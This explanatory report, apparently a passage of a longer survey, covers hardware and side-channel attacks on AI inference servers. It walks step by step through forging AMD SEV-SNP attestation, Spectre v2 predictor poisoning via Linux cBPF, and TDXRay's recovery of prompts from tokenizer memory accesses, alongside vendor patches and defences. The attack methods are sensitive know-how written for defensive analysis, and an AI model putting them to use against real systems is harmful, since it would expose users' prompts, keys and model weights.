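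The largest models usually run on data-centre GPUs such as the H100, which have high-bandwidth memory. Lin and colleagues knew of no successful Rowhammer attack on the high-bandwidth memory in server GPUs, although they cite an NVIDIA notice that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs may be susceptible. They also list the attack's effect on a GPU in confidential mode as unknown. The evidence therefore applies most directly to operators who serve smaller models on workstation cards, especially if several customers share a card. Lin and colleagues also confirmed the driver flaws on a laptop GPU and on the L4, a server GPU, but they simulated the bit flips because they could not produce real ones on either.

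### Boot firmware beneath a confidential VM

A confidential VM should withstand an attacker who has gained root on the host. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) defeated this protection on AMD's SEV-SNP using only software. The attacker controls the hypervisor and the boot firmware (UEFI). SEV-SNP does not require customers to trust either, so the attack falls within AMD's threat model.

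SEV-SNP tracks page ownership in what AMD calls the reverse map table. The table has an entry for every 4 KB page of memory, and the hardware checks it to block the hypervisor from altering pages that belong to a confidential VM. The table is itself in main memory, so some of its entries protect its own pages. It initially contains only zeros, and the hypervisor can still overwrite it. When the host turns on SEV-SNP, the AMD Security Processor is supposed to fill in the entries that secure the table.

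The Security Processor's writes travel over Infinity Fabric, the network inside the chip that connects processor cores, memory and devices. The fabric has separate routing rules for memory and for devices. The Security Processor appears to set the memory rules before any untrusted code runs, and Schlüter and colleagues could not change them. The boot firmware sets the device rules and should then request a lock on them. The researchers modified their test machine's firmware so that it never made the request. The Security Processor did not check for the lock, and SEV-SNP started anyway.

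The researchers then changed the device rules to cover the addresses of the ownership table. This worked because the fabric applied the device rules first to the Security Processor's writes, whereas it uses the memory rules for writes from ordinary cores. It sent the Security Processor's writes to a location with no device behind it and discarded them. SEV-SNP finished starting up with no error, but the table still had the contents the attacker had left there. The attacker could then edit the table and remove the protection from any page.

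### Why the attacker can forge attestation

For each confidential VM, the Security Processor keeps a guest context page. It includes the hash of the VM's initial code, which later goes into the attestation report. The page is encrypted, but only the ownership table prevents the hypervisor from overwriting it. AMD's memory encryption is also deterministic, so the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext.

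An attacker can therefore start the genuine software, copy its encrypted hash, start an altered version, and overwrite the new encrypted hash with the copy. The Security Processor decrypts the copy to the genuine value, puts that value in the report and signs the report. The forgery worked every time, and because the signature is authentic, the customer has no reason to reject the report. Physical attackers have forged reports by stealing the signing key, but this attack works without extracting the key from the chip.

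Schlüter and colleagues also read and changed the memory of a VM that had already passed attestation with genuine software. SEV-SNP has a debug mode in which the host can ask the Security Processor to decrypt a VM's memory. Customers can check in the attestation report that this mode is off, but the setting is stored on the guest context page, which the attacker can alter after the check. The attacker can change the page's ciphertext but cannot choose the decrypted value, so each change has a 50% chance of switching debug mode on. Over 1,006 trials, switching it on took an average of 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds. The VM cannot detect any of these attempts.

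For an inference service, this exposes the prompts, the outputs and any keys in the VM, including the session key for traffic to a GPU in confidential mode.

The researchers tested one server with a Zen 5 processor, the EPYC 9135. They had no suitable board for older generations, and they did not try the attack on rented cloud machines, partly because it might have damaged them. An outside intruder would find it hard to replace a server's boot firmware, and some motherboards accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer. But these obstacles do little to stop a cloud provider that designs its own motherboards, and confidential VMs are supposed to protect customers from the provider.

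### What AMD patched

AMD published its bulletin on the flaw (CVE-2025-54510), *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), on 14 April. AMD attributes the flaw to the Security Processor's firmware, which failed to verify the lock. It had already sent corrected firmware for its main server chips to manufacturers between 26 November and 15 December 2025. The bulletin's description mentions only some Zen 5 products, but its list of fixes also includes the older EPYC 7003, 8004 and 9004 series. Customers with those chips should install the update even though nobody has publicly demonstrated Fabricked on them.

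The bulletin rates the flaw at 5.9 out of 10 and lists loss of integrity as the only impact. The score looks too low, since Schlüter and colleagues used the flaw to read a VM's memory as well as change it.

AMD also lists the minimum firmware version that customers should require in an attestation report, which is the part of the fix they can enforce themselves. A hostile provider could decline to install the update, but its attestation reports should then show an old version. The demonstrated forgery replaces the hash of the VM's software and does not change the firmware version.

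The bulletin does not address the routing order, which Schlüter and colleagues consider a second root cause. They could not tell whether it was a hardware bug, a deliberate design or a signal lost on the way through the chip, so they could not say whether firmware can correct it. They think locking the device rules is enough to stop Fabricked if the Security Processor rebuilds its own map of memory after the lock.

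### A second attack through the same fabric

*BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) describes another attack that exploits the routing order. Two of the researchers behind Fabricked and a colleague reported it to AMD in September 2025, less than two months after the report on Fabricked, and presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. The attack requires control of the hypervisor but not of the boot firmware, so an intruder who takes over a running host could use it.

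The attack relies on small components inside the processor whose configuration registers have movable addresses. The hypervisor can move these registers but lacks the privilege to write to many of them. The Security Processor has that privilege. The researchers therefore started a dummy confidential VM with debug mode on, moved a component's registers so that they overlapped the VM's memory, and asked the Security Processor to write to that memory. The Security Processor checked the address against its map, found that it belonged to the dummy VM, and sent the data, which the chip delivered to the registers instead. This is a confused deputy attack, in which an attacker gets a more privileged component to act for them.

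Two of the components together give access to the network that configures the whole chip. The researchers used this access to turn off the IOMMU's ownership checks. They then used an ordinary graphics card, under the hypervisor's control, to read and write the memory of protected VMs. They forged attestation every time and turned on a victim's debug mode in all 100,000 trials, in 3.2 milliseconds on average. The attack worked on both Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors.

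AMD issued two vulnerability numbers, CVE-2025-61971 and CVE-2025-61972. It rates the second at 8.5 and says it might let an attacker run code on the Security Processor itself. AMD released the fixes to manufacturers in late 2025, on the same dates as the fixes for Fabricked. It published the details on 12 May 2026, but on 24 September it removed the minimum attestation values from the bulletin, so customers can no longer use it to look up which firmware version to demand. The value for Fabricked may be a reasonable substitute, because the two sets of fixes seem to come in the same firmware packages, but AMD does not say that this value proves the BreakFAST fix is present.

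Neither paper establishes whether Intel's TDX has the same weakness. Schlüter and colleagues could not study Intel's routing because Intel does not document it. They cite a Google review that considered malicious boot firmware on TDX and found no weakness, but the reviewers complained about missing specifications and source code. On their project page, *BreakFAST* (2026), Giersfeld and colleagues call it an open question whether similar attacks exist on Intel and Arm chips. A customer who switches from AMD to Intel to avoid this weakness would be moving to a less examined design, which may or may not be safer.

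### What a patch can change

Vendors can close most of these routes, at least in their published form.

| Attack | What blocks it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| macOS exploit on M5 | An update from Apple | Other kernel bugs, and Macs without the update |
| GPUHammer | ECC, in its published form | Memory cells that can still flip |
| GDDRHammer and GeForge | An active IOMMU blocks access to the CPU's memory | Attacks that stay within GPU memory |
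| GPUBreach | ECC; checks in NVIDIA's driver would block the step to root | Memory cells that can still flip, and stolen GPU data if only the driver changes |
| Fabricked | AMD firmware that verifies the lock | Possibly the routing order |
| BreakFAST | AMD firmware that locks the movable addresses | Possibly the routing order |

NVIDIA's position on its driver is less clear than AMD's on its firmware. Lin and colleagues reported GPUBreach to NVIDIA in November 2025, and the company replied that it might update its existing Rowhammer notice. NVIDIA can use that notice to advise operators to turn on ECC, but fixing the unchecked values in the driver requires a code change.

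Patches have different effects on the two kinds of machine. SEV-SNP is designed to keep the hypervisor out of a confidential VM, so AMD's fixes restore that isolation. If no other flaws remain, a hostile administrator can no longer read the VM's memory directly but can still observe its activity from outside.

An ordinary server has no such boundary to restore. A kernel update stops an outsider from using a particular bug to reach ring 0, so an operator should install it promptly, but it doesn't reduce what ring 0 can do. An administrator with the right to load a kernel module, or anyone who steals that administrator's credentials, can read prompts, keys and weights on a fully patched machine without exploiting a bug.

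## Experiments on speculative execution

A program with no special rights can sometimes read the kernel's memory, or another program's, without taking over the kernel. Spectre attacks do this by exploiting speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions before it knows they are needed. These attacks leak data slowly, but the keys that protect an inference service are short, so even a slow leak could expose them. Chipmakers and operating-system developers have been patching variants since 2018. Two recent variants, Branch Target Reuse and VMScape, worked on machines with the existing defences in place.

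### How Spectre v2 works

A processor can execute hundreds of instructions in the time it takes to fetch one value from main memory. If that value determines which instruction comes next, the processor guesses instead of waiting. This often happens at an indirect branch, a jump whose destination the program computes as it runs, for example by looking up which function to call. The processor stores the destinations of recent branches in a table called the branch target buffer. As Oracle explains, the processor uses the branch instruction's address to look up a prediction in this table.

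Spectre v2, also known as branch target injection, plants a false prediction in the table:

1. The attacker trains the predictor. Their program repeatedly runs a branch that shares a table entry with a branch in the victim's code, and each time it jumps to an address the attacker has chosen.
2. The victim reaches its own branch. The real destination hasn't arrived from memory yet, so the processor uses the one in the table and starts running the code at that address. This code, called a gadget, is usually a few ordinary instructions from the victim's own program that happen to do what the attacker needs.
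3. The gadget reads a secret and uses it to choose a second address to read. Suppose the secret is a byte with the value 75, and the gadget treats it as a position in an array. The processor then copies item 75 into the cache, the small, fast memory next to its cores.
4. The real destination arrives. The processor discards the gadget's results and continues from the right place, but item 75 stays in the cache.
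5. The attacker, who cleared the array from the cache beforehand, times a read of each of its 256 items. Item 75 comes back much faster than the others, so the secret was 75. The attacker repeats the process for the next byte.

*PerSpectron* (2026), a paper on detecting such attacks, describes the same cache steps for Spectre v1. In this attack, the attacker trains the processor to run past a bounds check, which stops a program from reading beyond the end of an array. Spectre v1 therefore needs a suitable check in the victim's code. Spectre v2 is more flexible because, as *SpecIBT* (2026) notes, it can make the processor jump to arbitrary addresses. Cache timing can also leak secrets without speculation, but only if the victim's normal work leaves a revealing pattern, which speculation lets the attacker make the victim's code produce.

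### Why correct application code is not enough

A program without ordinary bugs can still leak its secrets through speculative execution. Its code never instructs the processor to jump to the gadget, and every test shows the right results because the processor discards the wrong ones. A memory-safe language doesn't help, since it restricts what the program does but not what the processor executes speculatively.

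Permission checks don't stop Spectre v2 either, because the gadget runs with the victim's rights and reads the victim's own memory. By contrast, *PerSpectron* explains that in Meltdown, an attack from the same period, the attacker reads memory they have no right to read, and the processor raises the error too late to keep the data out of the cache. Chipmakers could fix Meltdown by enforcing the permission check earlier.

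Constant-time code, which AMD recommends as a defense against several other side channels, protects a secret only along the path the programmer wrote. In a Spectre v2 attack, the processor speculatively runs a different piece of code while the secret is still in memory. A gadget in an unrelated library can therefore leak the key from a carefully written encryption routine.

Developers can harden a program against speculation, such as by having the compiler replace indirect branches with instructions that avoid the predictor. They have to do this throughout the program, including in libraries they didn't write. *SpecIBT* points out that Spectre attacks still sometimes succeed against the Linux kernel after years of work by many developers, and that projects with fewer resources seem to be more vulnerable. An inference server typically combines a web server, a tokenizer, a language runtime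 and the GPU maker's libraries, so its operator would have a lot of code to check.

### Flushing and partitioning the predictor

The more general defences act on the predictor. An operating system can flush it when the processor switches from one program to another, using the Indirect Branch Prediction Barrier (IBPB) command on Intel and AMD chips. Flushing erases the attacker's training, so the victim's branch does not follow a false prediction. The victim runs more slowly until the predictor has relearned its branches, so operating systems flush only at switches classed as risky.

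Partitioning the branch predictor avoids the need to relearn predictions. The processor labels each prediction with the privilege level that produced it and ignores predictions from other levels, so an ordinary program cannot influence the kernel's branches. This depends on the processor applying the labels correctly, and it doesn't separate two programs running at the same privilege level.

Both defences have failed in practice. Wikner (2024), in *Cross-Process Spectre Exploitation*, found that a microcode bug in Intel's Golden Cove and Raptor Cove core designs left some return predictions in place after a flush, and used it to attack one process from another. In 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich broke Intel's partitioning by exploiting a race condition (Semiconductor Engineering, *Compromising Spectre v2 HW Mitigations By Exploiting BPRC (ETH Zurich)*). The predictor recorded some branches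 only after the processor had changed privilege level, and so gave them the wrong privilege label.

Some attacks do not depend on such defects. An attacker may be able to get the kernel to train the predictor with the kernel's own branches. Even perfect partitioning wouldn't prevent this. Oracle also notes that two threads running on the same core can share predictions. Flushing the predictor between programs doesn't help in that case, because the attacker and the victim run at the same time.

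### Branch Target Reuse

Predictions can become dangerous when a program's code changes, and flushing them only when the processor switches programs does not address this. A just-in-time (JIT) compiler produces machine code while a program runs, deletes it when it is no longer needed, and puts new code in the same memory. VUSec's *Branch Target Reuse* (2026) shows that the processor can keep a prediction for the deleted code and apply it to the new code. VUSec, a security group at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, developed the attack with researchers from Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Italy for the ACM CCS 2026 conference.

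Their main target was a JIT compiler inside the Linux kernel. Linux lets ordinary programs give the kernel small filters written in a simple language called classic BPF (cBPF), which the kernel checks and compiles. The seccomp feature uses these filters to restrict which requests a program may make to the kernel. Linuxiac's *New Spectre-v2 BTR Attack Can Leak Linux Kernel Memory* lists Docker and Chrome among the software that relies on classic BPF. It adds that systems are still exposed even if administrators have disabled the newer eBPF for ordinary users, a common precaution.

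The attacker installs and runs a filter so that the predictor records where it starts, then replaces it with a second filter that overlaps the same memory. When the kernel next calls a filter, the processor follows the old prediction and lands in the middle of the new code. The bytes there are constants that the attacker chose. They are harmless as constants, but they form a gadget when the processor interprets them as instructions. The kernel doesn't catch this because it checks only what the filter does when it runs from the beginning.

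This let the researchers read arbitrary memory on recent Intel processors despite all the enabled defences. As a demonstration, they started `su`, the Linux command for switching users, which loads the hash of the administrator's password into memory. They then followed the kernel's list of running processes to find `su`, read its page tables and searched its pages for the hash. Xakep's *Новая разновидность проблемы Spectre v2 угрожает процессорам Intel, AMD и Arm* (2026) gives average times of three minutes on Raptor Cove and five on the newer Lion Cove. According to OpenNET's *BTR* (2026), the researchers demonstrated the exploits on Ubuntu 24.04.

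A second exploit bypassed constant blinding, an optional kernel setting that disguises a filter's constants so that an attacker cannot choose their bytes. The researchers hid their instructions in the filter's jump distances instead.

An attacker who steals a password hash still has to guess the password and check each guess against the hash, which may fail if the password is strong. The more important result for an inference service is that an unprivileged program read the memory of the administrator's process. On an unpatched machine, the same method should be able to read keys and prompts in the inference server's memory.

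The evidence is weaker for other software. In Firefox's JavaScript engine, old predictions survived on Intel chips long enough for an estimated leak of tens of bytes a second, but VUSec did not build a complete browser attack. In GraalVM, Oracle's runtime for several programming languages, VUSec made the processor speculatively jump past the instruction that confines untrusted code to its own memory. But GraalVM's background activity erased the predictions before the researchers could use them, although VUSec thinks better timing might solve this. All the Intel, AMD and Arm processors they tested showed the underlying behaviour, but both complete exploits are for Intel.

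Linux developers track the fixes as CVE-2026-64507 and CVE-2026-64508. The kernel now flushes the predictor on every core when a new filter reuses memory from one that has already run, and it tries to avoid such reuse. It also makes instructions harder to hide in a filter. Phoronix's *Branch Target Reuse, BTR* reports that these changes entered Linux in July 2026, about two months before the public announcement, and that developers had already added them to older supported versions. Oracle randomises where GraalVM puts compiled code. Mozilla considered flushing but prioritised running each website in a separate process.

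The hardware vendors told VUSec that suitable mechanisms such as the barrier already exist and that software should use them. According to Xakep, the researchers believe that only hardware changes can eliminate this class of attack. Until then, each JIT compiler needs its own fix, and updating Linux doesn't protect a plug-in system that has a separate compiler.

### Two reported leak rates

VUSec reports that its Linux exploit runs at 8 bytes a second. TechRadar's *Notorious Spectre CPU vulnerability returns hitting JIT engines via side channel attacks* instead gives expected rates of 5.7 kilobytes a second on Raptor Cove and 5.4 on Lion Cove, about 700 times as fast.

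The lower figure, 8 bytes a second, is better supported. VUSec, which built the exploit, explains that such a slow leak is enough because the attacker follows pointers and reads very little. Three minutes at that rate would yield about 1,400 bytes, which fits the explanation, while 5.7 kilobytes a second would yield about a megabyte. The higher rate could describe the leak in isolation, without the work of a full attack, but TechRadar does not say what it measures. An operator should treat the higher rate as an unconfirmed worst case.

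### VMScape

Branch Target Reuse lets a program attack the kernel it runs on, while VMScape, published in 2025 by Graf, Rüegge, Hajiabadi and Razavi of ETH Zurich, lets a rented virtual machine attack the host. On many Linux hosts, the hypervisor consists of KVM, the part of the kernel that runs the virtual machine's code, and QEMU, an ordinary process that provides the machine's virtual disks and other devices.

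Existing defences stopped the virtual machine from training branches in the host's kernel, but did not fully protect QEMU. According to the team's summary, reproduced in Openwall (2025), the branch predictor on every AMD Zen processor up to Zen 5 cannot distinguish the host from the virtual machine. Linux flushed the predictor when it switched between processes or virtual machines, but a virtual machine runs in the same host process as its QEMU, so switching between them triggered no flush. The attacker could therefore train the predictor inside the virtual machine and then make a request that QEMU had to handle.

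The paper's abstract, quoted by Semiconductor Engineering, reports a leak of 32 bytes a second, including disk encryption keys, from an unmodified QEMU process on an AMD Zen 4 host. The team found related weaknesses on AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 5 and on Intel's older Coffee Lake. Newer Intel chips separate host and guest better, though not completely.

Each virtual machine normally has its own QEMU process, so the experiment shows that a customer can steal secrets the cloud provider keeps in that process, but not that a customer can read a neighbour's prompts. The attack could still lead to wider access if the provider stores a credential there that works on other machines.

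The researchers proposed flushing the predictor when a virtual machine returns control to the host. TechRadar's *New Spectre-based CPU vulnerability allows guests to steal sensitive data* describes this as a low-overhead fix. In *More Information on VMSCAPE* (2025), Intel says that its existing mitigations can stop the attack and that Linux has patches to apply them to QEMU and similar software.

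### What an attacker could take at these speeds

The two teams targeted a password hash and disk-encryption keys, not an inference server, so neither experiment is evidence that anyone has stolen prompts or weights this way. But the leak rates give an idea of which secrets would be worth trying to steal.

| Secret | 8 bytes/s (Branch Target Reuse) | 32 bytes/s (VMScape) | 5.7 kB/s (unconfirmed) |
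|---|---|---|---|
| 32-byte key | 4 seconds | 1 second | Under 0.01 seconds |
| 2,000-byte prompt, about 300 words | About 4 minutes | About 1 minute | Under half a second |
| 16-gigabyte model | About 63 years | About 16 years | About 32 days |

These times are the size of the secret divided by the leak rate. They assume that the attacker knows where the secret is, makes no errors, and can keep reading for as long as necessary. Finding the secret can take much longer than copying it, which is why a single password hash took minutes. The VMScape column is included only to compare speed, because that attack reads QEMU's memory, not the inference server's.

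Keys are the most attractive target because a service's long-term private key may be only 32 bytes long and can stay in the same place in memory for weeks. An attacker who steals a credential for the storage system that holds the model file could download the whole model at network speed, so the time needed to copy the model from memory matters less.

Prompts are harder to steal because they don't stay in memory for long. If a request takes 20 seconds, an attacker reading 8 bytes a second gets at most 160 bytes of the prompt, even if they find it immediately. Erasing buffers therefore helps much more against this attack than against a hostile kernel. That advantage is lost if the server leaves old prompts in memory. It would also shrink at the unconfirmed higher rate, because the attacker could copy a typical prompt in under a second.

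Model weights are mostly out of reach because these attacks work through the CPU's memory and cache, so they cannot directly read a GPU's separate memory. The weights do pass through host memory while the server loads them, but a leak of 8 bytes a second would capture only a few kilobytes in that time. A server that keeps part of the model in host memory and computes on it with the CPU exposes that part for longer, though copying it would still take years. It is more realistic for an attacker to reach the weights indirectly, by recovering the administrator's password from its hash, logging in, gaining control of the kernel, and reading the GPU's memory through the driver.

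### Who can run code beside the server

All of these attacks require the attacker to run code on the same machine as the inference server. Someone who can only send prompts over the network cannot install a filter or train the predictor in this way.

The risk from a co-tenant depends largely on whether the two customers share a kernel, as containers on the same machine do. A customer in one container could use Branch Target Reuse to read another container's memory if the machine lacked the July patches and the attacker's container allowed its programs to install filters. Customers in separate virtual machines each have their own kernel, so the Linux exploit would reach only the attacker's own virtual machine. An operator who rents whole machines has no co-tenants but may still run untrusted code on them.

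Plug-ins are one source of such code. A plug-in that runs inside the serving process without a sandbox can read the prompts directly, so it doesn't need a side channel. Speculative attacks matter when the operator relies on a sandbox to confine the plug-in. VUSec's threat model for GraalVM covers this case, with a plug-in or a user's script running in a sandbox designed to resist Spectre.

Many AI services let a model write and run code, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. The user influences what that code does, and the author of a web page the model reads may influence it too. A sandbox usually limits the code's access to files and the network, but the code can still execute instructions and measure time. Browser sandboxes have the same problem. *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (2026), which studies speculative leaks in the cloud, cites attacks that stole login tokens from web applications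 in Firefox, and others that read sensitive data from Safari and Chrome on Apple's M2 and M3 chips.

Running the sandbox in the same confidential VM as the inference server doesn't solve this, because both depend on one kernel that handles their data as plaintext. If the tool has its own VM, an attack on its kernel exposes only the data in that VM. If the tool also runs on separate hardware, it shares no predictor or cache with the inference server.

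## Experiments that infer prompts and models from side channels

A speculative attack reads the contents of memory. An attacker can also infer a prompt from which memory locations an inference server accesses, without reading their contents. Memory encryption does not prevent this because it hides the data at each address but not which addresses the processor accesses, and during inference those addresses often depend on the text.

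In two steps of ordinary inference, the memory locations the server reads depend on the prompt. The tokenizer looks up pieces of the prompt in a vocabulary. The model then uses each token's number to fetch a row from its embedding table, which holds one list of numbers per token. Anyone who can tell which vocabulary entry or embedding row the server read can identify the token it was processing.

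Programmers of cryptographic libraries have long tried to avoid such patterns. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025), a paper on stealing neural network weights, says that machine-learning libraries have had less attention, even though a model's weights may be as sensitive as a cryptographic key.

### A two-word example

A tokenizer usually keeps its vocabulary in a hash table, which divides the entries into numbered buckets so that the program doesn't have to search every entry. A fixed rule, the hash function, computes the bucket number from the text. If a bucket has several entries, the program compares the text with each one in order until it finds a match.

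Suppose a vocabulary has six words, and the hash function divides the number of letters in a word by three and takes the remainder. Each entry is on its own page of memory.

| Bucket | First entry | Second entry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | "leg", page A | "sudden", page B |
| 1 | "back", page C | "pain", page D |
| 2 | "chest", page E | "fever", page F |

A user types "chest pain". The word "chest" has five letters, so the program goes to bucket 2, finds a match on page E and stops. The word "pain" has four letters, so the program goes to bucket 1, compares it with "back" on page C, then finds a match on page D. After each lookup, the program returns to other code on page S.

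An observer who sees only page numbers records E, S, C, D, S. Each search ended on the last vocabulary page before an S, so an observer who knows the layout can identify the words as "chest" and "pain". The observer can rule out page C because the program continued past it to D. Stronger encryption of these pages would not prevent this.

In real vocabularies, many tokens share a page. Meta's Llama 3.2 has 128,256 tokens, which the inference program llama.cpp spreads over 2,175 pages, so a page number only narrows the choice to about 59 tokens. To identify the token, the attacker also needs to know which cache line the program used. A cache line is the 64-byte unit in which the processor copies memory into its cache.

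### Tracing a confidential VM from the host

Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) built TDXRay to record both kinds of information from confidential VMs under Intel TDX. The attacker controls the hypervisor and needs no physical access or malicious code inside the VM. Intel leaves defence against such side channels to software developers.

On some older designs, a malicious host could remove its own permission settings for a page and wait for the VM to trip over the change. TDX puts those settings under the control of a trusted module from Intel. But a host still has legitimate reasons to rearrange memory, for instance when it moves a VM to another machine, so the module offers commands to block and unblock ranges of the VM's pages. TDXRay uses these commands as follows:

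1. The attacker blocks every page that holds part of the vocabulary.
2. When the VM tries to use one, the processor pauses the VM and reports the page's address to the hypervisor.
3. The attacker records the address, unblocks that page alone and lets the VM continue.
4. When the VM reaches another blocked page, the attacker checks which cache lines of the previous page it used, blocks that page again and repeats the process.

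For the fourth step, the hypervisor reads the VM's memory under the wrong encryption key. The memory controller returns only zeros, so the contents stay secret, but the read time reveals whether the VM had used that cache line. On one Xeon processor, a read took about 350 cycles if the VM had not used the line and over 150 more if it had. Cached data normally arrives faster, but here the processor must first remove the VM's copy because it cannot keep the same line under two keys.

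By default, TDXRay does this check without a timer. It puts the read inside a hardware transaction, a group of memory operations that the processor either completes together or cancels. If the VM's copy is in the same core's cache, the processor cancels the transaction. Hornetz and colleagues compared the two methods on an old implementation of AES encryption, a common benchmark in security research. Timing succeeded in 99.4% of runs with 2,000 encryptions per test value, while transactions succeeded in every run with 100 encryptions per value.

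The attacker also blocks a page that the tokenizer's code uses after each lookup, like page S in the example. When the code tries to use that page, the attacker knows that one lookup has ended, and checks the cache before the next begins and other activity overwrites the evidence.

### Finding the vocabulary in memory

The attacker has to locate the vocabulary in physical memory before reading anyone's prompt. The server's program file shows how the tokens are arranged within each page, but the operating system scatters the pages.

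To find the relevant pages, the attacker sends three prompts. The first repeats a chosen token about ten times, the second repeats it about twenty times, and the third repeats a different token. The attacker looks for a page whose use doubles from the first prompt to the second and stops in the third. This is needed for only one token per page, because the rest of the page follows from the known layout.

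For Llama 3.2, the search took about ten seconds per page, a total of roughly six hours, and used about 4,000 prompts. Hornetz and colleagues calculate that testing 50 tokens in each prompt would reduce this to about 120 prompts. The locations stay valid until the server process restarts, so one search is enough to record any number of users.

The attacker needs the model's vocabulary but not its weights. Companies often adapt a public model into a private one and keep its vocabulary, and encrypting the weights of such a model does not stop the attack. The published attack would not work directly against a model whose vocabulary the company had built from scratch and kept secret.

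### How much of a prompt TDXRay recovered

The victim in the main tests was a confidential VM with one virtual CPU and 8 GB of memory. It ran llama.cpp entirely on the CPU, with the one-billion-parameter version of either Llama 3.2 or Google's Gemma 3. The researchers sent it 500 single-sentence questions from a public dataset and recorded each one once.

The raw recording includes extra lookups because the tokenizer tries many fragments of a word before it produces the final tokens. When a fragment is not in the vocabulary, the tokenizer searches to the end of a bucket without finding it, and the attacker mistakes the last entry for a match. But the recording also contains a stretch in which the tokenizer looks up the final tokens in order. The researchers used GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model, to pick out the original question.

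They scored each result by its edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the recovered text into the original:

similarity = 1 − (edit distance ÷ length of the longer text)

A 60-character question with five wrong characters, for example, scores about 92%.

| Result over 500 questions | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity | 91.5% | 94.2% |
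| Recovered exactly | 287 | 316 |
| Similarity below 50% | 26 | 14 |

Most of the results in the average are perfect. For Llama 3.2, the 213 questions that the attack did not recover exactly still averaged about 80%, which is usually enough to understand a question.

A second test used 500 invented customer profiles, each with a name, address, email address, US Social Security number and credit card details. The researchers counted a success only if the exact item appeared in the raw recording, and did not use a language model to clean it up. They recovered the Social Security number from 90.8% of profiles with Llama 3.2 and 99.8% with Gemma 3. The card number, expiry date and security code were all correct in 79.2% of profiles with Llama 3.2 and 93.6% with Gemma 3. They recovered addresses less often, partly because a single wrong character counted as a failure. With Llama 3.2, for example,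 the full stop in "Ave." often came out as a slash, though the address would still be usable.

An attacker would still have to find these items among the fragments, but card and Social Security numbers have recognisable formats. This test is a better measure of the practical danger than the average similarity, because an attacker may want only one line of a long prompt.

Both accuracy tests assumed that the attacker had already located the tokens. The researchers located them with near-perfect accuracy for Llama 3.2, so the assumption is reasonable there, but the percentages do not include failures at that stage. The single virtual CPU also made the attack easier. A production server may tokenize many users' prompts at once on several cores, and the researchers did not test whether TDXRay could separate them. Other inference software might arrange its vocabulary differently and would need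 its own analysis.

Running the model on a GPU would probably not prevent the attack, because the tokenizer usually stays on the CPU. Users would also be unlikely to notice it, since tokenizing a question under observation took an average of 62 milliseconds for Llama 3.2 and 346 for Gemma 3. Hornetz and colleagues expect a similar attack to work on the model's answers, because turning tokens back into text also involves a lookup that depends on the token, but they did not try it.

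TDXRay reports the underlying leaks on all three Xeon processors tested, which came from three generations. In November 2025, the researchers notified Intel and six companies that use or plan to use confidential computing for AI. TDXRay's methods are specific to Intel, so these results do not measure how well a host could trace tokenization on AMD's chips.

TDXRay blocks a VM's pages, which requires control of the hypervisor, and a co-tenant does not have that control. *If it's shared, it's vulnerable* (Kaiser, 2026), a conference talk by an NVIDIA engineer, therefore misdescribes the attacker when it presents TDXRay as an attack by one customer on another. The talk recommends giving each customer a whole machine, which keeps co-tenants away from the cache but does not stop an operator who runs the hypervisor on that machine.

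### A tokenizer with no telltale pattern

Hornetz and colleagues also tested a defence that replaces the hash table with a data-oblivious map, whose memory accesses look the same to an observer whichever token the program looks up. The simplest such map reads the entire vocabulary for every lookup. Practical designs read much less and keep moving the data around, so that the observer cannot infer the token from the location being read.

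A defense with less overhead is to keep the hash function secret, so that the attacker cannot predict which bucket a word belongs to. The researchers do not consider this sufficient, because an attacker might recover the secret or find an approach that does not need the full layout.

The oblivious map needs fixed-size entries. Llama 3.2's longest token takes 128 bytes, and a smaller limit speeds up the map but excludes longer tokens. A 32-byte limit excluded 3,976 vocabulary entries, but these made up only 0.0018% of the tokens in a collection of Wikipedia text with more than 100 million tokens. An 8-byte limit affected about 10% of the text.

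Depending on the size limit, the oblivious map took between 52.5 and 369 times as long per token as an ordinary C++ hash table. The ordinary table is so fast, however, that the oblivious map still takes only microseconds per token. At ten microseconds per token, for instance, a 10,000-token prompt would take a tenth of a second, which is usually less than the model would take to process the prompt and write an answer.

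It is still uncertain how much the map would slow a real service, because the researchers timed it by itself on a desktop processor, not inside a confidential VM or as part of a complete inference server. They suggest that long prompts may need a more efficient design. The map also protects only the tokenizer's lookup. The server can still leak information if it reads the embedding table on the CPU or uses an ordinary array to turn the model's output back into text.

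### Attacks from another program on the same machine

Two other experiments assume a much weaker attacker, an ordinary program that runs on the same machine as the inference server and has no control over the host. The program cannot block access to memory pages, so it relies on Flush+Reload, which clears data from the cache and times a later read. Spectre attacks use the same method as their last step.

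This works only if both programs share the same physical copy of the data. Many inference programs map the model file directly into memory to save time and space. If the attacker's program maps the same file, the operating system gives it the same pages. The attacker can then monitor the embedding table, whose position in the file is publicly known for common formats.

In *I Know What You Said*, presented at USENIX Security, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025) used this method on desktop computers with recent Intel processors. They targeted a user running a language model locally for privacy. The attacking program needed permission to read the model file but not administrator rights, and it never sent the model a prompt.

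A model writes one token at a time and feeds each one back through the embedding table, so the attack captures the output as well as the input. Output tokens arrive at regular intervals, which reveals their order and helps the attacker discard false signals. Input tokens pass through the table almost at once, so the attacker learns which tokens the prompt contained but not their order. The researchers trained one language model to repair the output and another to put the input tokens in order, using the recovered output as a guide.

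Across five models and five sets of prompts, the average character similarity between recovered and original text was 94.8% for outputs and 82.7% for inputs. Input similarity fell sharply as prompts became longer, and was 32–34% for prompts of about 200 tokens.

The paper also reports an average cosine similarity of 98.7% for output and 98.0% for input. This measure uses a language model to compare the meaning of two texts, and it makes the recovery of inputs look better than it was. In one test, the researchers had their model guess the prompt from the recovered answer, without the cache data about the input. Cosine similarity fell only from 96.9% to 91.5%, while character similarity fell from 76.2% to 55.2%. Much of the apparent success with prompts therefore comes from answers, which tend to repeat their questions. The attack still exposes the subject of a conversation, but the cosine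 scores are poor evidence that an attacker could recover the exact name or number from a long prompt.

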